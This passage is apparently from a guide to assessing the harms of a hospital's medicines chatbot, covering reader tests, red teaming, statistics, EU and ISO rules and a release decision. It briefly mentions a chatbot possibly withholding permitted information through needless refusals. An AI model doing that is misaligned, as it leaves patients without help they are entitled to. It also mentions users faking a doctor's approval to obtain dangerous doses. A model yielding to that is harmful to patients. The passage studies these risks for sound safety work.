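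The ratings also assume that the user acts on the advice, so they do not measure how people interpret it or whether they rely on it. In a second example, a father with no savings and $3,500 of expensive credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. The model first advises him to put all of it in a savings account while he decides, which costs him money because his debt grows faster than his savings. Its second step includes paying off expensive debt. The harm to him may depend on whether he reads that far, and only a test with readers could show how many people do.

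For the hospital, the study is a good reason to give its raters patient profiles and to recruit vulnerable people for its own tests.

### NIST's three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods, has tried running tests of models alongside tests with people. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot had three scenarios: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals that suit a person's diet, and planning a trip with factual information.

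Each scenario involved three kinds of testing. In model testing, the application received fixed prompts, such as a request for a barbecue recipe suitable for someone with a nut allergy. Red teamers tried to make it break its rules, for example by getting it to include a forbidden ingredient. Field testers planned a meal to suit their own preferences and chatted until they felt they had what they needed. Annotators labelled the conversations, and both groups of human testers filled in questionnaires.

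The pilot's scenarios pose little danger to anyone, so it is easy to run with volunteers. For instance, TV spoilers stand in for private or dangerous information (NIST, 2025). But people may read an answer about a sitcom quite differently from one about their medicine.

NIST combined the results in measurement trees. The leaves of such a tree are individual data points, and each node above them summarises the nodes below it by a stated rule, such as the mean or the maximum (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, *Branching Out*, 2025). A reader can trace the overall score back to the answers that produced it.

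The rule for combining values can change the result. Suppose one branch contains the values 1 and 3, and another contains 2 and 2. If every node takes the mean, both branches and the whole tree score 2. If every node takes the maximum, the first branch and the whole tree score 3. An assessor worried about a rare but grave answer should be wary of the mean.

In the pilot, individual responses fed into a score for each question, then into separate scores for testers and annotators, then into a score for each kind of testing. The overall risk score was the highest of those three. All scores ran from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. For the meal planner, the calculation was:

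field testing = mean of 2.03 (testers) and 3.56 (annotators) ≈ 2.80

overall = maximum of 6.30 (model testing), 3.39 (red teaming) and 2.80 (field testing) = 6.30

If NIST had used the mean in the last step, the meal planner would have scored about 4.2. Greenberg and colleagues note that the 6.30 came from a small number of responses. They present the trees as descriptions of each application, not as a ranking, because the scores do not yet include a measure of uncertainty.

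Testers and annotators often disagreed about the same field tests:

| Application and task | Field testers' perceptions | Annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 1.67 | 3.06 |
| B, television | 5.00 | 3.58 |
| C, meals | 2.03 | 3.56 |

Testers saw less risk than annotators in the travel and meal planners, and more in the television application. This is partly because the two groups were asked different questions. Testers judged whether the information was helpful, accurate, complete and satisfying, while annotators also looked for broken rules, irrelevant material and outdated information.

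Testers gave the television application a score of 0, the lowest possible risk, for revealing spoilers, while annotators gave it 3.26 for breaking rules. The annotators' rule also covered withholding permitted information, so they may have been counting needless refusals. That would fit the testers' scores of 5.00 for being unhelpful and 5.00 for being incomplete. Alternatively, the testers may have missed spoilers because they hadn't seen the series.

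Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for why the meal planner scored poorly in model testing but testers viewed it favourably. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble real use. The first would be the most worrying for a hospital. The scores cannot show which explanation is right.

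NIST designed field testing to help reveal what content people are exposed to, and whether, how often and for whom an interaction has a good or bad effect. The pilot partly does this. The conversations show what each tester saw, and the questionnaire asked how likely testers were to cook the meal or take the trip, which measures intention rather than action. The three trees also draw on only 19 field testers, far too few to show how often anything happens.

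### When nobody in a test comes to harm

Suppose the hospital tests its chatbot with 1,000 people and none of them takes a dangerous action. The true rate may still be above zero. If each person has a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that nobody in a group of *n* people makes it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

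(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By this rule, known as the rule of three, a test of 1,000 participants with no mistakes puts the upper limit on the risk at about 0.3%. If each of the hospital's 40,000 monthly conversations carried that risk, 120 a month could end in a dangerous action. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 participants with no mistakes, so a red team is often a better way to look for failures this rare.

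The limit is also much weaker for small groups. If only 100 of the 1,000 participants read the language poorly, the limit for them is about 3%, which is again 120 conversations a month, this time out of their 4,000.

The rule assumes that participants resemble the real users, that their results are independent, and that the test detects every mistake. A hundred people who each read ten answers provide less evidence than 1,000 people who each read one, because someone who overlooks the word "not" in one answer may well overlook it in another. If the researchers notice only half of the mistakes, the limit doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

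### Following people after release

Some harms take months to develop, so a one-hour test would miss them. For example, a patient who uses a chatbot might gradually stop phoning the pharmacist, or skip a tablet whenever the chatbot mentions a side effect. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends experimental designs for studying people who use an algorithm repeatedly.

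Logs can cover many people. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker, from January to August 2025. The records include the level of care the tool recommended and what users said they intended to do, but not whether they went to a doctor. Users chose between a questionnaire and a chatbot, so any difference in results between the two may reflect differences between the people who chose them.

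Diaries provide more detail about fewer people. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients described each day the health advice they had sought from language models, shared the conversations, and reported what they had discussed with their doctors and how the doctors' advice differed from the models'. These records can connect an answer to what a patient did next. However, a daily question about the chatbot may make patients more careful with it, and those who become confused or very ill may stop replying.

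Neither method shows what would have happened without the chatbot. The hospital could find out by releasing it on half of its wards, chosen at random, and comparing patients' records after six months. This would measure consequences directly, but it would require many patients. Suppose 2% of patients on blood thinners normally have a serious bleed in that time and the chatbot raises this to 2.5%. The hospital would need nearly 14,000 such patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could instead compare more common events, such as running out of tablets early, which may indicate double dosing.

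Without records of how people understood outputs and acted on them, researchers can easily overstate how close those outputs came to causing harm. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review, describes a study in which experts and non-experts agreed that only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers about people's symptoms were correct. The review notes that the study did not count misdiagnoses or delays in treatment.

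### Consent and vulnerable participants

A participant who knows which mistake the researchers are looking for will probably avoid it. For this reason, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* presented its study as research into general attitudes and did not reveal its aim or hypotheses. That seems acceptable for a questionnaire about trust, but participants in a study involving medicines need to know more before they agree. The hospital can tell them that some of the instructions may be wrong or hard to follow, without identifying the particular mistake, and explain everything at the end.

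The explanation at the end is a safety measure as well as a courtesy. A volunteer who takes a blood thinner herself could go home believing that she should double a missed dose, and the test would then have caused the harm it was meant to study. A pharmacist should therefore check what each participant believes before the participant leaves.

People who read poorly may also misread the consent form, so the researcher should read it aloud and ask them to explain it back. Patients may be afraid to refuse a request from the hospital that treats them, so it is better if someone outside their care team asks them to take part.

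It is usually better to include vulnerable people and make the test safer than to leave them out. If the hospital leaves them out and then releases the chatbot to everyone, they face the same risk at home with no pharmacist in the room. The test can use fictional patients and dummy tablets, much as Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to limit the risk to their participants. Some tests are still unacceptable, such as giving a diet plan to a girl recovering from anorexia to see whether she relapses. In that case, the judgement of clinicians who treat eating disorders has to replace the test.

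### The hospital's three tests

To test the misread answer, the hospital recruits 900 people who read the language poorly and randomly divides them into three groups of 300. One group gets the existing leaflet, another gets the chatbot's original answer, and the third gets a revised answer that says "take one tablet at the usual time" and leaves out any mention of doubling. Each person then counts out dummy tablets for a fictional patient. At 20 minutes each, this takes 300 hours. The results are invented:

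| What participants read | Counted out two tablets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Existing leaflet | 30 of 300 | 10% |
| Original answer | 36 of 300 | 12% |
| Revised answer | 9 of 300 | 3% |

The revision reduces mistakes by 9 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 5 to 13. The original answer may be no worse than the leaflet, because a difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. If the hospital decided beforehand that no more than 1% of readers should get this wrong, the revised answer fails, because its true error rate is probably between about 1.6% and 5.6%. The hospital might add a picture of a single tablet and test again. By the rule of three, even if 300 people all answered correctly, the test would only just show that the rate is below 1%.

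To test the misapplied answer, 150 carers read that they can take ibuprofen for their own back pain, and another 150 read an answer about something else. All 300 then choose a painkiller for a fictional father on a blood thinner. Suppose 27 carers in the first group (18%) choose ibuprofen, and 21 in the second (14%). Without the second group, the hospital might have blamed the chatbot for all 27 mistakes, when most would probably have happened anyway. The 4-point difference is too uncertain to show that the answer did any harm, but the results show that many carers don't know about the danger, and the chatbot could warn them.

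In the test of the manipulated answer, 100 volunteers who do not take blood thinners read one of the dangerous answers that the red team obtained, and 35 of them count out two tablets. This result may underestimate the problem, because the volunteers have no reason to want a double dose, whereas a patient who invents a doctor's approval is already hoping to hear that he can take two tablets.

The 12% applies only to people who read poorly and receive that particular answer. Like the other percentages, it is not the share of all conversations that end in a mistake. To estimate how many patients would take a double dose in a month, the hospital also needs to know how often poor readers ask about a missed blood thinner and how many of them would check with someone before taking the second tablet.

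## The detailed impact analysis: combining the evidence and deciding

The hospital now has guesses from the screen, a table of stakeholders, three harm statements, a batch of rated attacks and some results from readers. In the detailed impact analysis, it has to use this evidence to reach a decision. The chatbot already answers patients' questions, so "release" here means approving a revised version for general use. The hospital also has to decide what the current version may do until then.

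### Correcting the screen

In the Council of Europe's full assessment, assessors check the harms found in the initial screen against better evidence, look for harms the screen missed, and evaluate how severe and how probable each harm is. They work out how each harm could happen before they rate it. If a team skips this step, one member may rate "misreading a dose" while picturing an extra painkiller, and another while picturing a fatal bleed.

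| What the screen recorded | What the team has learned since | Entry in the detailed analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A misread dose is "possible" or "unlikely" | Readers have counted out tablets | A measured rate for each group of readers |
| The number of people is unknown | Logs show how often the chatbot gives dosing instructions | The number of conversations, with the number of people still unknown |
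| Nothing about advice reaching the wrong patient | Some carers chose ibuprofen for a father on a blood thinner | A new harm, though most of the mistakes happened without the chatbot's advice |
| Nothing about people who cannot use the chatbot | Managers may shorten the telephone line's hours | A new harm to affected non-users |

Some corrections, such as the one from the ibuprofen test, make the chatbot look safer. Neither red teaming nor a reading test could have revealed the harm in the last row, because the people harmed never receive an output.

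### Rating each harm for each group

Scale is how serious the consequence would be. The Council of Europe has assessors ask who would suffer the harm most acutely, since an extra tablet that may have no effect on a healthy adult may seriously harm someone with failing kidneys.

Scope includes the number of people harmed, how long the harm lasts, and a group's level of exposure, which is the proportion of its members harmed. Assessors then look for effects that build up. For example, if the local surgery and the pharmacy chain also replace their telephone lines with chatbots, a patient who cannot use one may have nobody left to ring, even though each organisation's own assessment found only a small loss.

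Reversibility depends on how much effort it would take to return people to roughly where they were, which also differs between groups. A patient whose daughter notices the bruises may get to hospital within an hour, while one who lives alone may wait two days.

Probability estimates can rest on measurements, judgement and knowledge of the context. It helps to record the basis for each figure, because the number alone doesn't show whether it came from a pharmacist's judgement or a test with 300 readers.

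| Harm and group | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Basis for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread dose, poor readers | None to fatal, depending on the medicine | A tenth of conversations | Lower if they don't realise they need help | Test with readers |
| Misread dose, other readers | The same | Nine-tenths of conversations | Higher if they notice and phone | Test with readers |
| Manipulated answer, patients who want a larger dose | Often grave, because they ask about risky medicines | A few dozen conversations a month | Low after a serious bleed | Red teaming, and a guess about how often patients try |
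| Misapplied answer, relatives of carers | Can be grave | Unknown | Low after a serious bleed | Test with carers, inconclusive |
| Lost telephone advice, people who cannot use the chatbot | Varies | Unknown, and could last for years | The line can reopen, but missed advice may already have done harm | Judgement about managers' plans |

### What EU law requires

The Council of Europe's method is voluntary, but Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance.

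*Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment* (Zhang, Skoric and Sileno, 2024) lists what a fundamental rights impact assessment must contain. An organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, which categories of people the system may affect, the potential harms, and the measures for intervening and reducing risk. It must also share the results with an oversight body.

None of this applies yet as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

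Article 27 requires an organisation to identify affected people, but not to speak to them. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory version of the assessment, points out that Recital 96 suggests involving stakeholders, but recitals explain a law and do not create duties. Zhang and colleagues also report legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero's criticism that the article does not require organisations to assess the severity and likelihood of harm to each right. A hospital could therefore comply by listing "patients with low literacy" beside "risk of misunderstanding", without finding out how many of them misunderstand.

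Under the 2026 amendments, an organisation whose data protection impact assessment already meets one of the obligations may refer to that assessment or copy in the relevant parts, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU's AI Office must also produce a template questionnaire, which did not exist when *Proposing PaFRIA* appeared. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a European digital rights network, warns that cross-referencing could narrow these assessments to data protection risks. That would be a serious loss for a medicines chatbot. A data protection assessment should cover a neighbour who types in somebody's diagnosis, but it could miss a patient who misreads "do not double the dose", because that mistake doesn't expose any personal data.

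The hospital's chatbot probably falls outside Article 27, which covers systems used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act. Those purposes include triaging emergency patients, but not giving general information about medicines. If the chatbot counted as a medical device, it could be high-risk under a different part of the Act, to which Article 27 does not apply. The draft guidelines described in Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* treat these two routes to high-risk status separately and give examples. The hospital should get legal advice on the chatbot's status, but that status doesn't affect how many patients misread a dose.

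### What ISO/IEC 42005 recommends

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, known as ISO/IEC 42005, is an international standard for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. ISO lists the first edition, from May 2025, as the published version. The standard offers guidance, so it does not by itself require organisations to identify or consult anyone.

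The ISO/IEC standard's contents page has separate headings for directly affected parties and other relevant parties, followed by benefits, harms, system failures and foreseeable misuse. The final draft defines an interested party as a person or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or perceive itself to be affected. This definition is broad enough to include a father who takes whatever is in his pillbox.

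Under the draft's definition, reasonably foreseeable misuse can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users", and a note mentions elderly people, children and people with disabilities. A patient who pretends that his doctor approved a double dose therefore belongs in the assessment as an ordinary user behaving predictably.

### Expected numbers of dangerous answers and misreadings

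The hospital's earlier reading test covered one answer about a blood thinner. To estimate harm across the whole service, the team needs figures for dosing advice in general, so it runs two more tests. All the results here are invented.

After some repairs to the chatbot, red teamers make 500 attempts to get dangerous dosing advice, and pharmacists judge that 15 succeed. Separately, 100 people who read the language poorly and 100 others each read a typical dosing answer and count out the tablets. Twelve of the poor readers and two of the others get it wrong.

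The team assumes that 0.1% of conversations are adversarial, meaning that somebody tries to talk the chatbot out of its safeguards:

adversarial conversations = 40,000 × 0.001 = 40 a month

dangerous answers = 40 × (15 ÷ 500) = 1.2 a month

A quarter of all conversations contain a dosing instruction, which makes 10,000 a month. If poor readers take part in a tenth of these, as they do in conversations overall, then:

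misreadings by poor readers = 1,000 × (12 ÷ 100) = 120 a month

misreadings by others = 9,000 × (2 ÷ 100) = 180 a month

A 95% interval shows how far each figure could be off because of chance in the tests. If the team repeated a test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, gives these results:

| Event | Rate | 95% interval | Expected a month | 95% interval |
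|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answer to an adversarial user | 3% | 1.8% to 4.9% | 1.2 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| Misreading by a poor reader | 12% | 7.0% to 19.8% | 120 | 70 to 198 |
| Misreading by another reader | 2% | 0.55% to 7.0% | 180 | 50 to 630 |

The last interval is very wide because it is based on only two people's mistakes. If the hospital tested 1,000 other readers and 20 of them misread the answer, the range would shrink to about 120 to 280 a month. Testing them would take more than 330 hours at 20 minutes each, so it is worth doing only if the result could change the decision.

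These figures are also averages. With 1.2 dangerous answers expected a month, about 30% of months would have none, so a manager should not take a single month without one as proof that a repair worked.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

The intervals leave out every error except chance in who or what the team happened to test. The estimates also assume that:

- One conversation in 1,000 is adversarial. Nobody has measured this, and if the true share were one in 100, there would be 12 dangerous answers a month.
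- Patients succeed as often as red teamers. They have less practice, but an anxious patient may keep asking.
- The pharmacists recognised every dangerous answer and flagged no safe ones.
- A quarter of conversations contain a dosing instruction. If this came from a sample of 400 conversations, the true share could be anywhere from about 21% to 29%.
- Poor readers receive dosing instructions as often as everyone else.
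- The volunteers read as patients do at home, and the test's answers resemble the real ones in length, wording and choice of medicines.
- Each conversation has one instruction and one reader who acts on it. A carer and a patient who both read the answer might catch each other's mistakes, or might each give a dose.
- The chatbot and its users stay much the same from month to month.

The guess about adversarial users is the least reliable, because it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Searching the logs for claims of medical approval would improve it.

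### How severity could reverse the ranking

The team expects 300 misreadings and 1.2 dangerous answers a month, a ratio of 250 to 1, but the two counts measure different things. A dangerous answer is only an output, which the patient might not follow. In the reading test, people had already counted out the wrong number of tablets, though many of those mistakes would involve medicines that do little harm in the wrong dose.

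To compare the two, the team estimates the chance that a single event ends in serious injury. For a dangerous answer, this has to include the chance that the patient believes it. The following figures are guesses of the kind that pharmacists would have to check against clinical evidence:

| Event | Events a month | Chance of serious injury from each | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answer | 1.2 | 1 in 5 | About 3 |
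| Misreading, if many involve risky medicines | 300 | 1 in 500 | About 7 |
| Misreading, if few do | 300 | 1 in 2,000 | About 2 |

A one-in-five chance of serious injury would be far too high an estimate for a single extra tablet. It is more believable if the manipulated answers approve a double dose every day until the next appointment. Misreadings cause more of the serious injuries unless a dangerous answer is at least 250 times as likely as a misreading to cause one. In the last row it is 400 times as likely, so dangerous answers rank first even though they are rare.

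Severity could also reverse the order of the two groups of readers. The poor readers account for 120 misreadings and the others for 180. But suppose half of the others who misread notice the mistake before swallowing anything, perhaps because they check the box, and only a tenth of the poor readers do. That leaves 108 wrong doses among the poor readers and 90 among the others.

### Multiplying scores

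Many organisations avoid such guesses by scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. A team might give misreadings 4 for likelihood and 2 for typical severity, for a total of 8. Dangerous answers might get 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, for a total of 5, so misreadings would rank higher.

The scores only rank the levels, as with the Turing Institute's form, so a team could equally well label the five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 without changing their order or meaning. Misreadings would still score 8, but dangerous answers would now score 16 and come first, even though nothing had changed for any patient. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of labels. The scores also shrink a 250-fold difference in frequency to a fourfold one.

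The team can multiply frequency by severity when it has real frequencies and a defined outcome, such as serious injuries, because the sizes of those numbers are meaningful. If it has only a rough ranking, it is more honest to use a written rule. For example, the hospital might decide that a pharmacist must review any harm that could kill, however rare it seems.

### What the total hides

The 300 misreadings are 3% of the conversations with a dosing instruction, but poor readers misread 12% of the time, six times the 2% rate for other readers. Poor readers take part in a tenth of these conversations and account for 40% of the misreadings. The 2% rate is based on only two mistakes, so the true ratio between the groups' rates could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 26. Even so, the groups are unlikely to be equally at risk.

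The total is just as unhelpful for choosing a remedy. Suppose one change to the wording cuts the poor readers' rate from 12% to 3% and does nothing for anyone else, which leaves 30 + 180 = 210 misreadings a month. Another change halves the others' rate and does nothing for the poor readers, which leaves 120 + 90 = 210. A manager who sees only the totals would call the two changes equally good, although the first removes most of the extra danger to poor readers and the second widens the gap between the two groups.

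Rates alone can mislead too. If the hospital looked only at the group with the highest rate, it could miss that most of the people who misread an answer belong to the other group. The report should give each group's rate and count, with the intervals.

### Choosing mitigations

The Council of Europe suggests choosing remedies from a hierarchy, with the most desirable first:

| Level | Meaning | What the hospital could do |
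|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Change the system or its use so that the harm does not arise | Pass dosing questions about blood thinners and other high-risk medicines to a pharmacist |
| Mitigate | Make the harm less likely or less severe | Reword other dosing answers, add a picture of the tablets, and ask patients how many they will take |
| Restore | Return people as nearly as possible to their earlier situation | Give anyone who took a wrong dose a quick route to monitoring and treatment |
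| Compensate | Make up for harm in money or in kind when nothing better is possible | Pay for losses through the hospital's complaints process |

Compensation ranks last because money cannot undo a bleed in the brain. The hospital still has to plan for the last two levels, since the earlier ones will not prevent all harm.

Handing questions to pharmacists takes a lot of their time. If one dosing conversation in 20 concerns a high-risk medicine, pharmacists will receive 500 a month, or about 83 hours of work at ten minutes each. The software that recognises the medicines will also miss some, especially misspelled ones. If it catches 95%, the chatbot will still answer 25 of these questions a month.

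The Council of Europe advises assessors to map how harms depend on one another, and remedies can also conflict. A chatbot that rejects every claim of medical approval will contradict patients whose doctors did change the dose. Referring everyone who makes such a claim to a pharmacist avoids this, but only if someone answers at night. If the referral adds an eight-hour wait, a patient may miss a dose instead of taking a double one.

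A remedy is also useless to people who don't know it exists or can't show what happened. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never obtained his conversation with ChatGPT. The hospital should make it easy for patients to save a conversation, tell them in plain language how to report a problem, and accept complaints from people who never used the chatbot, such as the father whose daughter fills his pillbox.

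### Deciding on release

The Council of Europe sees this stage as an opportunity to revisit the "zero questions", including whether an existing process would do the job better. The hospital now has some evidence to answer that question. In its earlier test, 10% of poor readers misread the leaflet, 12% misread the chatbot's original answer, and 3% misread the revised one.

If the leaflet's 10% misreading rate also held for dosing advice in general, and poor readers would otherwise have used the leaflet, about 100 of the 120 monthly misreadings would have happened anyway. The original chatbot would add about 20, though the true effect could be anything from 30 fewer to 70 more. The revised answer did better than the leaflet by 7 percentage points, with a plausible range of 3 to 11. Withholding the new version could therefore leave poor readers worse off.

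That argument has limits. The comparison comes from one answer about one medicine. A chatbot that replies at 3 a.m. may also prompt people to act when they would otherwise have waited for the pharmacy to open. And 3% still exceeds the 1% limit the hospital set in advance. Raising the limit now because the result was inconvenient would defeat most of the purpose of setting one.

The hospital decides as follows:

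- It approves the revised version for questions about side effects and for dosing questions about lower-risk medicines, starting on half of its wards.
- It does not let the chatbot answer dosing questions about medicines on the pharmacists' high-risk list. Those go to a pharmacist, and this applies to the current version immediately.
- The telephone line keeps its present hours, because some patients cannot use the chatbot.
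- The chatbot warns anyone who asks about ibuprofen not to give it to a person on a blood thinner without asking a pharmacist.
- The medical director signs the decision, which lists the remaining risks and names the person responsible for each measure.

This still means accepting some misreadings every month, as does handing out the leaflet. The signed record should include the expected number of misreadings for each group, so that the people who accept the risk know what they are accepting.

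### Findings that reopen the screen

The hospital already has triggers for screening again, such as a new model or a new language. The detailed analysis adds some that come from its own weakest assumptions:

| Finding | Why it reopens the screen |
|---|---|
| More than 1% of conversations in the logs are adversarial | Dangerous answers could be ten times as common as the team assumed |
| More than 5% of poor readers misread the reworded answers in a repeat test | The main mitigation does not work as well for ordinary dosing advice |
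| The chatbot answers more than 50 high-risk dosing questions in a month | The handover is missing twice as many as planned |
| Pharmacists take more than an hour to reply at night | The handover may be delaying urgent advice |
| Managers propose shorter telephone hours | People who cannot use the chatbot would lose their alternative |
| Staff want the chatbot to sort emergencies | The purpose, the possible harms and perhaps the legal duties would change |

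The last two are plans, and the hospital should reassess before carrying them out. The ISO/IEC final draft recommends this order for any change that calls for reassessment. People who assess a change afterwards tend to defend what the organisation has already paid for.

### Telling a sound assessment from a completed form

An assessment form can be filled in completely and neatly and still be almost worthless. Zhang and colleagues built a program, modelled on AHA!, that can fill in much of an assessment by itself. It lists stakeholders, harms, affected rights and remedies, then uses GPT-3.5 to rate each harm's severity and likelihood from low to very high. Many of the impacts on rights it listed were not meaningful. A current model would write more convincing entries, which makes a reviewer's job harder, but it still could not determine how many of this hospital's patients misread an answer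 unless somebody had tested the patients.

A reviewer should therefore start with the evidence behind an entry. "Risk of misunderstanding: medium. Mitigation: use clear language" would fit almost any chatbot. An entry is specific to the chatbot under review if it reports that 12 of 100 people with poor reading skills counted out the wrong number of tablets, and includes the answer they read and the date of the test. The reviewer can pick a few figures at random and ask to see the test records. A guessed probability is acceptable if the assessment labels it as a guess.

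An assessment that confirms every rating from the screen, adds no harms and leaves the product unchanged was probably written to support a decision already made. The reviewer can ask which finding surprised the team, which planned feature the team dropped, and whether it set its limits before seeing the results. The reviewer can then check the answers against dated drafts, which are more reliable than memory.

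*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more systematic method for reviewers from outside the team that built and deployed the system. The reviewers examine both the results and the process that produced them. A table lists who is responsible for what at each stage, and the reviewers interview everyone from leaders and developers to users and affected communities. They compare the system with a rubric of good practice, then write a report with recommendations.

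Kim and colleagues tried this on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They describe their evidence as early and did not test whether a better process leads to better outcomes. A hospital could follow every step and still harm patients. But interviews can reveal problems that don't show up in the paperwork, such as a person named as the owner of a risk who has never heard of it.

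The reviewer should also look for missing people by choosing one vulnerable group and following it through the whole file. This is a better check than reading the stakeholder box found on many forms, which can be filled with "patients, carers and staff". If people who read poorly appear in the stakeholder table but not among the test participants, or in the test but not in the release decision, the analysis has left them out. The reviewer can also ring two community pharmacists, which takes only an afternoon, and ask what problems confused patients have been bringing to the counter. If both describe a problem that appears nowhere in the assessment, the reviewer should send the assessment back.
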